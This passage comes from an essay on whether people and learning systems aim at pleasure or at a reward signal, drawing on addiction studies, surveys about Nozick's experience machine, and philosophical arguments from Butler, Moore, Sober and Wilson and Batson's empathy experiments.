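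Of these drugs, tobacco addicts the largest share of people who have ever used it, even though nicotine gives no strong pleasure. This is hard to explain if people become addicted in proportion to how good a drug feels. Tobacco's legality, its low price and the many small doses smokers take each day may also contribute. The figures include people who tried a drug only once, and one dose of heroin is weak evidence of how someone would respond to an electrode that ran for a lifetime.

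American soldiers in Vietnam had much more contact than that. The sociologist Lee Robins studied them in the 1970s and found that about one in five enlisted men had become addicted to narcotics there, mostly heroin or opium. In the first year after they came home, only about one in twenty of those men became addicted again, although many more used narcotics occasionally. They had left the war, and also the places and people they associated with the drug, which would matter if incentive sensitisation is right. More generally, Robinson and Berridge report that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

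The veterans turned heroin down after long experience with it, so people can refuse the drug even after trying it. But their choice is not good evidence against hedonism. Heroin in America could bring withdrawal, illness and prison, and someone who cared only about pleasure and pain would take those into account too.

### When animals have something else to choose

Laboratory animals may take cocaine for as long as it is available. But Ahmed, a neuroscientist in Bordeaux, points out that standard experiments give them no alternative, so heavy use may be an ordinary response to having nothing better to do. When his group offered rats one lever for cocaine and another for water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin, most chose the sweet water. *Cocaine is low on the value ladder of rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) reports further choice experiments and concludes that rats value cocaine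 less than researchers had supposed.

A different test had suggested the opposite. When each reward requires more presses than the last, rats keep working for cocaine long after they would have given up on saccharin. Redish thinks the two tests engage different systems, with habit driving the repeated pressing and deliberation deciding between the two levers. Cantin and colleagues had a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, and when doses follow one another quickly it builds up and makes a rat press more, regardless of how much the rat values the reward. They added a ten-minute pause after each reward to let the stimulant effect wear off. The rats' effort for cocaine then fell to about the level of their effort for saccharin, which did not change. This removes most of the contradiction between the tests. Redish's explanation may still help, because the rats worked about equally hard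 for the two rewards but preferred saccharin when they had to choose.

Redish also describes a subset of rats that choose cocaine over saccharin. These rats overvalue cocaine in other tests too, and will cross an electrified floor to reach it.

Social contact can also compete with drugs. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues reported that rats given a choice of two levers nearly always chose a short visit with another rat over a dose of heroin or methamphetamine. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction against Reacquisition/Reexpression of Cocaine Conditioned Place Preference* describes mice that had come to prefer the place where they received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse somewhere else abolished the preference, but four more cocaine sessions overcame the effect of the meetings, so experience could evidently train the preference in either direction.

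Drugs do much else besides raising dopamine, so a purer test is to let animals stimulate only their dopamine neurons. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues gave mice a lever that did this with light, and later added electric shocks to the feet. More than half the mice kept pressing despite the shocks, and the others largely stopped. This is strong evidence that the signal can train an animal to accept pain. It does not show that the signal was every mouse's goal from the start, since mice given the same stimulation responded so differently to the shocks.

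### Wanting to stop

Many addicted people say they want to quit, and some try to make themselves do it by throwing away their cigarettes or handing their wages to a relative on payday. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed such conflicts by distinguishing desires for things from desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. A willing addict has the same craving but is content to have it. According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain his own, so the craving moves him against his will.

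On this view, the unwilling addict does not, on reflection, want the drug, even when he takes it. But his wish to be rid of the craving is also a desire, and it is not obvious why it should represent him better than the craving does. For example, a man raised to be ashamed of sex might wish to be rid of his sexual desire, even though that desire represents him better than the wish does.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went much further in 1988, arguing that addiction can be rational. In their model, as Redish summarises it, people choose whatever has the highest value to them, and taking a drug makes it more valuable later. Once this feedback outweighs the harm, the user continues because taking the drug is now the best available choice. The psychologist Gene Heyman also regards addiction as a choice, not a disease, as Lewis explains in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"* (2011),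 an essay on Heyman's book. Users' responses to prices and vouchers, and the number who quit unaided, fit this view far better than the idea that addicts are automatons.

It is harder for Becker and Murphy to explain why anyone would hide cigarettes from herself, because a consistent chooser would have no need to. Redish points to the way people and other animals discount the future. The present value of a reward of size A after a delay of d days is roughly:

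value = A / (1 + kd)

Suppose k = 1, a cigarette is worth 50, and abstaining brings a benefit worth 100 five days after she would have smoked. With the cigarette in her hand, smoking is worth 50 and abstaining is worth 100/6, or about 17. Ten days beforehand, smoking is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and abstaining is worth 100/16, or about 6.3. She therefore plans to abstain and then smokes. If she gives her cigarettes away in advance, she abstains as planned. The formula explains her behaviour without any desires about desires, but it does not settle which of the two preferences is really hers.

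Robinson and Berridge take a position between choice and compulsion. They agree that addicted people can often resist, and that no outside force moves their limbs. But they argue that intense "wanting" distorts the process of choosing, so that the person chooses the drug, and they call this a motivational compulsion. They compare it to starvation, which can make food nearly irresistible. A recovering user may have to resist such urges many times, and giving in once can lead to relapse.

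### The signal or the drug?

Some drug-taking has no goal. Redish describes a rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese. If the rat is planning, it presses to get cheese, and it stops once the experimenter has made cheese disgusting to it. After long training it may press anyway, in which case cheese plays no part in the decision. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* presents a study in which 72 people with cocaine dependence and 53 healthy volunteers learned simple responses that earned points. When the researchers made some of the outcomes worthless, the cocaine users kept responding for them more than the volunteers did. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, suggest that drugs bias these low-level habits while the person's considered judgement of the drug's value stays low.

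Habit cannot account for the rest. As Redish says, a person who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not carrying out a well-practised routine. They have an aim, which they would probably describe as getting heroin, feeling high or escaping withdrawal. A hedonist can count the last two as support. Claim B requires the aim to be r or δ, and the evidence for that is poor. Heroin users will often accept methadone, which acts on the same receptors, so they may not want heroin itself, but wanting relief from withdrawal would explain this as well as wanting r or δ would. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting') of heroin versus cocaine* finds that the setting affects the value of heroin and cocaine to rats and people in opposite ways. If users wanted only the dopamine, it is hard to see why the setting would favour one drug over the other.

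Redish's equations show how a learner could pursue a drug relentlessly without having the signal as its goal. Like the simulated creature that moved towards blue blocks, the learner chooses by its value estimates. The surge D has inflated its estimate for the drug, but it never ranks its options by how much D or δ they would produce. If someone secretly swapped the drug for an inert powder, the learner would keep seeking the powder until the estimate fell. Before its first dose, it would not seek the drug, even though the drug would produce a large δ. A learner that wanted the signal and knew what the drug did would seek the drug from the start.

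Most people have heard what heroin does, and they do not go looking for it. A defender of claim B can answer that hearing about a drug is different from feeling it. That may be true of people who have never taken heroin, but the veterans had taken it. The defender can also fairly point out that real drugs have drawbacks that the philosopher's electrode does not.

As the objection says, trying a drug once can still change what a person later chooses. But a mother who expects heroin to make her neglect her child has a reason to avoid the first dose, and the more reliably the drug has that effect, the stronger her reason is.

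## Do people refuse the pleasure machine, and why?

Philosophers use an imaginary device, Robert Nozick's experience machine, to consider pleasure without the drawbacks of real drugs. Most people say they would refuse it, but the proportion depends heavily on how experimenters describe the offer, and with some descriptions most people accept.

### Nozick's machine and his three reasons

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate a woman's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two. While she is in the tank, she does not know she is there. Other people can plug in too, so she does not need to stay outside to look after them.

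Nozick thinks we would not use the machine, and gives three reasons:

- People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in the tank for years is brave or kind, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- They want to remain open to a reality deeper than anything people could construct.

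Nozick then imagines other machines that might make up for what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be. If people refused the experience machine only because they want to be a certain kind of person, they could first make themselves brave and witty and then plug in, but Nozick is sure they would not. A result machine produces whatever results its user would have achieved in the world. He finds even this disturbing because the machines would live people's lives for them, and he suggests that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

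In 1989 Nozick added a case without a machine. A man takes pride in his art and believes his partner is faithful and his children love him. In fact, critics snicker at his work, his partner has affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would wish this life on a child, however pleasant it felt. According to Nozick, the man wants his children to love him, and the thought that they do pleases him only because he believes it is true. A feeling of being in touch with reality would not be enough, since the machine could supply that too.

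### How the machine differs from an electrode

The machine produces varied, convincing but false experiences, which can include effort and grief. The electrode produces only pleasure or a reinforcement signal, and its user need not be mistaken about anything. Someone who hates being fooled might therefore refuse the machine but accept the electrode. Another person might see no point in bliss without content and prefer the machine, where she would at least seem to be writing novels.

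Refusing the machine therefore bears more directly on claim A, about pleasure, than on claim B, about the brain's signal. Nozick's question doesn't specify how much r or δ the machine would supply, and it could supply plenty of both. His 1989 version includes an optional random device, so the user could keep having pleasant surprises, and therefore positive prediction errors.

### How many people refuse?

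Most philosophers say they would refuse. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers whether they would enter the machine. Of 1,642 respondents, 77 per cent said no, 13 per cent said yes and 10 per cent gave other answers (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. They also did not specify the machine's details, so respondents may have imagined quite different machines.

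Experimenters have put more detailed versions of the thought experiment to students and online workers. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) compared Nozick's text with versions meant to remove irrelevant worries, some of them about a stranger called Boris. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made Boris's life equally pleasant inside and outside the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, slides for a talk, Weijers (2018) varied what happens to the respondent's family.

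| Study | Offer | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in; nothing known about life outside | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in; outside is a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in; outside is wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | For Boris; machine far more enjoyable | 82 | 55% |
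| Rowland, 2017 | For Boris; both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | For oneself; machine far more enjoyable | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) recounts how hedonists have used results like these to deny that most people share Nozick's intuition. But the studies did not all ask the same question. In the Boris scenarios and the 2018 surveys, Weijers and Rowland told respondents to ignore the effects on family, friends and society, and to say what was best for the person choosing. They were testing a claim about what is good for a person, not claim A. A mother who thinks the machine would be best for her can still refuse it for her children's sake.

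Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the students in the early studies were not representative, and that nobody answering a questionnaire faces a real machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* replies that a detached judgement is a better guide to what is valuable. That may be so, but claim A is about what moves people, so Smith's objection is fair here.

### Attachment to a familiar life

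People often keep what they have simply because they have it, a tendency called status quo bias. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that this bias best explains why people stay out of the machine. An experimenter can test this by making the machine the familiar option. People who value reality should then want to leave, while people who only want things to stay as they are should remain.

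The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of De Brigard's students wanted to return to a reality they knew nothing about, but only 13 per cent did when that reality was a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent, as the result of the whole experiment. This makes status quo bias look much stronger than it was, because few people would leave any tolerable life for prison.

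A rough calculation shows how much familiarity might matter. Suppose that p per cent of people would choose reality if neither life were familiar, and that familiarity moves b per cent towards the life they already have. In Weijers's 2014 study 84 per cent refused to enter, and in De Brigard's 54 per cent wanted to leave, so:

p + b = 84

p − b = 54

This gives p = 69 and b = 15, so a clear majority would still choose reality. But the two groups read different texts, and 54 per cent of 24 students is only 13 people, so the true figures could be very different.

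The result of the Monaco version is hard for both sides to explain. It offered the students reality and presumably a more luxurious life as well, yet half of them chose to stay in the machine. Someone who wanted only pleasure should probably have left, and so should someone who valued reality. Status quo bias may have kept them there. Weijers suggests in his talk that they may also have stayed because leaving meant losing their relationships. People may hold on to a familiar life for reasons other than pleasure, so the bias weakens Nozick's evidence without supporting hedonism.

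Weijers wrote the Boris story to remove the advantage of familiarity. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. A small majority of respondents recommended the machine.

That was about 40 percentage points higher than the share who accepted Nozick's original offer. In his 2018 slides, Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may itself reduce status quo bias, but it also changes what is at stake. Marta loves her daughter and has built a life around her, but she knows only how much Boris enjoyed himself, so she could sensibly recommend the machine to him and refuse it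 herself.

Some people answer differently for a stranger than for themselves. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, says that researchers have treated such answers as evidence of hidden biases, and tests the claim that professional philosophers are immune to them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. This is a good reason not to trust philosophers' answers above other people's, but it doesn't show that everyone who answers differently for a stranger is confused.

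### Disbelief in the machine

People may refuse the machine because they expect it to break down or to be less fun than promised. Experimenters can test for this by asking people for their reasons and excluding anyone who doesn't accept the terms, or by making the offer easier to believe.

In his 2014 study, Weijers asked participants for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected part of the set-up, and another 9 per cent said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers judged that a further 10 per cent showed overactive imagination, for instance by calling the machine scary or unnatural. This is unfair, according to the encyclopedia entry, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

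Sixty-six of Weijers's 79 respondents refused. If these three groups did not overlap, excluding them would leave about 31 people who refused and 13 who accepted. This count favours acceptance, because it keeps everyone who accepted, whatever their reasons. Disbelief therefore cannot explain most of the refusals in that study, unless people concealed it.

The 2018 survey made the offer easier to believe by asking respondents to imagine that they had already tried a machine and found life inside far more enjoyable than life outside. Of these respondents, 42 per cent accepted, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's text. Some of the difference probably comes from removing doubts, but Weijers also made the offer better by promising freedom from illness and disability. The two surveys also sampled different kinds of people.

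Philosophers are no better than laypeople at accepting the terms of the thought experiment. Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose it. Nozick says explicitly that the machine can provide the pleasures of love and friendship, but in 2016 the philosopher Ben Bramble argued that it could not, because artificial intelligence was too primitive in its use of language and facial expressions.

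### Duties to other people

Some philosophers in Löhr's study said they refused because they could not ignore a husband and son, or because a girlfriend would be sad. Researchers who study well-being treat these answers as mistakes, because Nozick stipulates that nobody needs the respondent to stay outside, but they are the most useful answers for assessing claim A. A man who gives up a lifetime of bliss for his son's sake appears to want something besides his own pleasure, though a hedonist can reply that the thought of plugging in is itself unpleasant. Experimenters who tell people to ignore their families remove much of the evidence against claim A. The table probably overstates how many people would accept the machine if they had to consider its effects on their families.

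Isolating concern for others requires changing what happens to the family while keeping the machine the same. In the scenario in Weijers's second 2018 survey, the respondent's family, friends and dependants had all accepted machines of their own, and she would have no further contact with them whatever she chose. Acceptance of the machine rose by 26 percentage points, to 68 per cent.

Relationships clearly matter, but the survey does not show why. A respondent whose family has gone has nobody depending on her, cannot have their company, and faces a lonely life outside the machine. A hedonist could explain the whole rise in acceptance by loneliness. A cleaner test would keep the family outside the machine and guarantee that they would do just as well without her. Anyone who then accepted the machine would previously have been refusing out of duty, while anyone who still refused might want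 their family's company or contact with reality.

Weijers also tested whether personal traits predicted people's answers. In the first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. These links disappeared in the second survey, and he had not yet corrected for the large number of traits he tested, so they may be due to chance.

### Dislike of deception

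If people refuse because life in the machine is false, they should choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant. The original Boris story could not test this because the machine gave him so much more pleasure than real life did. Rowland points out that people can value reality for its own sake and still think that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more students chose the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco.

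In Rowland's version, Boris has enjoyed both halves of his life equally and will be equally happy whichever he chooses. Seventy-three of the 81 respondents recommended reality. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland did not let respondents say that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. But as Rowland notes, people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and an even split would almost never become 73 to 8 by chance. When asked to explain their choice, only one of the 73 mentioned seeing no difference.

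A harder problem is that reality required no sacrifice from Boris. Someone who was nearly certain that only pleasure mattered would still recommend reality, in case she was wrong. The result suggests that people give reality some weight, though it could be very little. Even a little would refute claim A, provided that people also want for themselves what they think best for Boris.

Another way to test the role of deception is to offer the extra pleasure without the false world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) offered people an experience pill instead of a machine, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The encyclopedia describes the pill as changing how life feels, perhaps as cocaine does, without changing what the person perceives. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, so the rise does not measure dislike of deception alone.

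The pill resembles wireheading more closely than Nozick's machine does, and about half of the respondents would take it. However, someone who takes the pill can go on living with her children, which she could not do with the philosopher's electrode. Muehlhauser's version adds permanent isolation, but he gives no figures for how many people refuse it.

Nozick also separates falsehood from isolation by imagining a machine in which everyone floats in the same tank and shares one illusion. He thinks it would be less objectionable than a private machine, but still objectionable. If he is right, people want something besides pleasure and company. But that desire would give them less reason to refuse an electrode, which need not deceive anyone.

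### Choosing between jobs

Choices closer to everyday life avoid the strangeness of the machine. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave 2,699 people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but allowed only six.

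People said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time on average, and expected happiness predicted choices far better than any other single factor. But agreement between the two answers ranged from well below 50 per cent to above 95, depending on the scenario and how the researchers asked. It was lowest in scenarios that resembled what the students considered important decisions in their own lives.

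The exceptions followed a pattern. Among people who expected the same happiness from an option, those who thought it would bring more purpose, control over their lives, family happiness or social status were more likely to choose it. People also chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier. Careless answers could produce some disagreement, but the main results held up when the researchers gave some people the same survey twice, weeks or months apart, and when they put the two questions to different people in other versions.

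People's choices could match their expected happiness 83 per cent of the time even if they were aiming at something else. A father who wants his children to thrive will usually be happier when they do, so his choices will usually match his expected happiness whether he is aiming at their welfare or his own happiness. Cases where the two conflict are more informative, such as when he picks the job that he expects to make his family happier but himself less happy. These cases count against claim A, but not decisively, because the choices were hypothetical and questions about happiness or life satisfaction do not measure pleasure directly.

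*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines choices involving 126 aspects of well-being. One version of the paper reports over half a million choices by 896 people, and another reports over a million by 3,358. The researchers take the results on family relationships to support Aristotle's idea of flourishing. A hedonist could answer that family relationships are also a great source of pleasure, and that this kind of survey, unlike Nozick's machine, cannot separate the relationship from the pleasure.

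### The pleasure of pizza without the pizza

Alex Turner, who argues that reward is not people's main goal, offers a case that favours the hedonist. In it, a person about to eat a pizza must choose between the pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. Turner expects most people to take the pleasure, unless they are very hungry and need the calories. If they only wanted to have eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza. He concludes that experiences such as pleasure usually motivate people, though only weakly. His prediction is a guess, not a survey result, but it is hard to disagree with.

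When people eat pizza for fun, pleasure is an ultimate goal and the pizza is mostly a means to it. A hedonist can fairly ask whether other desires work the same way. Many travellers to Costa Rica, to take Muehlhauser's example, might be content with a perfect imitation of the beach.

But claim A holds only if people would give the same answer for every desire. Nozick's deceived father already has the pleasure of being loved without the love, and few people would choose his life. Turner's case supports claim B even less, because the person chooses a pleasure she can recognise and expects to feel. It is hard to see why she would accept a burst of dopamine that came with neither the pizza nor the pleasure.

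## Can a hedonist explain the refusal?

Someone can believe that pleasure governs everything people do and still expect most people to refuse the electrode. Whether these beliefs are consistent depends on how pleasure governs behaviour. Philosophers usually understand psychological hedonism as the view that people aim at pleasure in everything they do.

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, finds an ambiguity in the doctrine's most famous statement, Jeremy Bentham's remark that nature has placed people "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". The remark could mean that people aim at pleasure, or that pleasure shapes their aims without being one of them.

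### Three versions and one table

At least three different theories fit Bentham's words:

- **Expected pleasure:** people choose whatever they expect to bring them the most pleasure, minus pain, over their lives.
- **Pleasant thought:** people choose the option whose thought is most pleasant to them now.
- **Learned desire:** people choose what past pleasure has taught them to want.

Suppose Marta believes everything the surgeon tells her about the electrode. Suppose too that she has learned from past pleasure to want her daughter to thrive (strength 4), to see her friends (strength 2) and to have pleasant sensations (strength 3). The electrode would satisfy only the last desire. Her ordinary life satisfies the first two. It also contains pleasant sensations, which the table leaves out. The numbers are invented.

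| Version | What decides the choice | Electrode | Ordinary life | Marta's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pleasure | Pleasure she expects over her lifetime | 100 | 10 | Electrode |
| Pleasant thought | How pleasant the thought is now | −3 | +1 | Ordinary life |
| Learned desire | Total strength of the desires it would satisfy | 3 | 6 | Ordinary life |

Only the expected-pleasure version commits a hedonist to the same prediction for everyone who believes the offer. On the other two versions, the prediction varies from person to person. For example, a man with severe depression might find the thought of his ordinary life so bleak that he would accept.

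A defender of the expected-pleasure version could say that refusers want the electrode but fail to act on that desire through weakness of will. The entry on hedonism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that weakness of will can stop a hedonic motive from producing an action. But weakness of will usually leads people towards pleasure, and most refusers show no sign of inner conflict.

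### Butler's argument and Sober's objection

Many philosophers think the English bishop Joseph Butler refuted hedonism in a book of sermons published in 1726. He argued that appetites and passions aim at external things, and that getting those things pleases people only because they already wanted them. Suppose Marta's daughter wins a swimming race and Marta is delighted. If Marta had not cared who won, the result would not have pleased her. Her pleasure depended on already wanting her daughter to win, so, according to Butler, that desire cannot have been a desire for pleasure.

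The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks this does not follow. In *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), he objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. A hedonist can accept that Marta wanted her daughter to win and add that an earlier desire for pleasure led her to want this. People sometimes acquire desires this way. For example, a man who joins a chess club to enjoy himself has to start wanting to win before winning can please him.

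*Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a lecture handout on Sober's work, doubts that the earlier step is common. Someone who sees a cake usually wants it without first wanting the pleasant experience of eating it. That fairly describes how wanting cake feels, but a hedonist can reply that the desire for pleasure comes first without being noticed. Sober is therefore right that Butler did not prove his case, but the possibility of an earlier desire for pleasure is not evidence that it exists.

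Butler's argument also applies poorly to the electrode, even if it holds for swimming races. A newborn baby enjoys its first taste of sugar without having wanted sugar, and the pleasure of the current would presumably need no earlier desire either.

His other argument was that a person who thinks only about pleasure tends to miss it. Sober and David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist, answer in their book *Unto Others* (1998) that a sensible hedonist would take up friends and projects as the best way to get pleasure, instead of thinking only about pleasure itself. And even if people who pursue pleasure did do badly, that would not be a reason to think they do not exist.

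### When the thought of the machine hurts

Sober and Wilson reject hedonism but argue that the experience machine does not refute it. They accept that many people would refuse to connect, and they look for a hedonist explanation.

People may refuse because they dread the time between agreeing and losing touch with the world. Nozick had already asked why anyone would let a few moments of distress outweigh a lifetime of bliss. By the numbers in the table, the dread would have to reduce Marta's pleasure by more than 90 units in perhaps a minute.

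Sober and Wilson's better suggestion is that the pain comes earlier, while the person is still deciding. She finds it painful to imagine abandoning her family and work, and fairly pleasant to imagine carrying on. If these present feelings determine her choice, she refuses, however much bliss she expects. This is the pleasant-thought version of hedonism, and it is consistent with the refusal.

The handout calls the result a hedonism of the "present moment" and objects that people put up with unpleasant things for the sake of later pleasure all the time. A hedonist can explain many such cases. For example, a man books a root canal because the thought of months of toothache is worse than the thought of the drill. The prospect of future relief affects how he feels now. But if bliss is all Marta wants, the prospect of a lifetime of it should affect her in the same way, and far more strongly.

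The critics' explanation is that Marta already cares about other things. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) defends a form of hedonism but makes the same point, that people who admit they would feel distress before connecting are admitting that they want more than artificial experiences. The thought of leaving her daughter is painful to Marta because she already doesn't want to leave her, so the pain is not the reason she refuses.

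Nearly a century earlier, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had drawn the distinction that this answer needs. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) considers his own desire for a glass of port. The idea of drinking it gives him pleasure, and this pleasure helps produce the desire. Moore is willing to grant that some such pleasure is among the causes of every desire. But he already has this pleasure before he gets the port, so it cannot be what he wants. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher F. H. Bradley to say that hedonists confuse "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure".

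Moore also argues that someone who desired only pleasure might as easily reach for wormwood, a bitter herb, as for wine. This argument is weaker, because the belief that wine tastes better would lead that person to choose the wine. Moore's main distinction doesn't depend on this argument, and the distinction shows that the pleasant-thought version can be true while claim A is false. The pleasure determines which option is chosen without being the aim, as in the program that chose actions by pleasant thoughts of paperclips.

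The pleasant-thought version may also fit any choice Marta makes. If she refuses, the hedonist can say that the thought of the electrode was unpleasant, and if she accepts, that it was pleasant. The claim has content only if someone measures how pleasant people's thoughts are without inferring it from their choices. Suppose a pill made the thought of the electrode delightful for an hour but left Marta's beliefs and attachments unchanged. If the pleasant-thought version is right, she should sign the consent form during that hour. If she refuses, saying that the idea feels wonderful but her daughter needs her, the version is wrong. Nobody has run this experiment, and it would be hard to change how a thought feels without changing anything else.

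### Outcomes that a person never experiences

The handout describes smaller deceptions that avoid the strangeness of a life in a tank. In one, an only child moves to Australia and his parent will never see him again. Either he lives and sends postcards, or he dies and someone arranges for postcards to keep arriving. The parent's experiences are the same in both cases, so someone who chose only by expected pleasure would not mind which happened. Hardly any parent would be indifferent, even though the example involves no surgery or loss of a familiar life. This agrees with Rowland's finding that nearly everyone recommended reality to Boris when both lives were equally enjoyable.

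Some people give up their lives for results they will never see. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade does not find out whether his friends survived. A dying mother may spend her last good weeks arranging her children's education instead of going to the seaside. Batson and Shaw (1991) take seriously the selfish explanations for why some people gave up a place in a rescue craft. These people may have wanted to escape the guilt and shame of letting others die, wanted admiration or a reward after death, or simply not realised that they would die. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, adds that people can have a selfish motive without being aware of it.

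Guilt could explain some of these sacrifices. But the expected-pleasure version can explain the soldier's only if he expects that, should he survive and his friends die, the rest of his life would contain more pain than pleasure. Many survivors go on to have lives worth living, and a soldier could know this. If his aim were to avoid guilt, he should also be content to let his friends die and take a drug that removed the guilt. The pleasant-thought version explains these cases more easily, because the thought of saving his friends may be less terrible to him at that moment than the thought of watching them die. But Moore's point then applies again, because the thought is about his friends.

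### An argument from evolution

Sober and Wilson's own case against hedonism starts from the fact that parents care for their children. They compare two mechanisms by which natural selection might have brought this about. A parent with the hedonistic mechanism does whatever she believes will maximise her pleasure and minimise her pain, while one with the altruistic mechanism does whatever she believes will best improve her children's welfare.

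According to Sober and Wilson, evolution could have produced either mechanism about equally easily, since both need only beliefs and desires. The two should also use about the same amount of energy, because wanting someone else to eat takes no more calories than wanting to eat. But the hedonistic mechanism is less reliable. A parent who has it must notice that her child needs help and also expect that helping will feel better than the alternatives, which it may not at three in the morning.

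As an invented example, suppose parents notice a child's need 95 times in 100, and a hedonistic parent expects helping to feel better in 98 per cent of those cases. The altruistic parent helps 95 times, and the hedonistic parent about 93. A difference this small can matter over thousands of generations.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the hedonistic parent's belief might be so deeply built in that no evidence could change it, which would raise the 98 per cent to nearly 100. He also pointed out that natural selection does not always produce the better design. Garson accepts the second point but still thinks the argument is good evidence, because a mechanism with an extra part can fail in one more way.

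Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, raises a different objection. A parent could follow exactly the same rule as the altruist, but only because following it brings warm feelings and prevents guilt. Natural selection acts on behaviour, and this parent behaves just like the altruist, so evolution would not favour one over the other. This seems right if the two parents behave identically. The evolutionary argument then makes crude hedonism less likely, but not a version that leads to all the same actions as altruism.

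### Batson's experiments on empathy and escape

Thomas Hobbes once gave alms to a beggar and, when asked why, explained that relieving the man's distress also relieved his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts the story, which comes from John Aubrey's *Brief Lives*. If Hobbes was typical, people help in order to relieve the distress they feel at someone else's suffering, so they should help less when they can walk away.

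Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, tested this prediction in a 1981 experiment. He and his colleagues had 44 women (Themantic Education, *Key Theory & Studies*, 2023) watch a young woman called Elaine receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actress, and the shocks were fake. After two of the ten planned rounds, she appeared to be suffering badly, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place for the rest.

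The researchers varied two things. They led half the women to believe that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which was meant to produce high empathy, and the other half to believe that she was very different. Half of each group could leave after two rounds if they did not swap. The others would have to go on watching. *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, a post by Muehlhauser, discusses the results:

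| | Agreed to swap when leaving was easy | Agreed to swap when they would have to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The women with low empathy behaved as Hobbes's explanation predicts. Most of them helped only when they would otherwise have had to watch more of Elaine's suffering. Nearly all the women with high empathy helped, even when they could leave. One of Muehlhauser's readers wondered why they helped slightly more often when leaving was easy. Each of the four groups had eleven women, so the difference of nine percentage points amounts to one woman.

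Groups of eleven are small, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, and that people who feel little empathy consistently help less when escape is easy. Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that people who feel empathy help only to get away from an upsetting sight.

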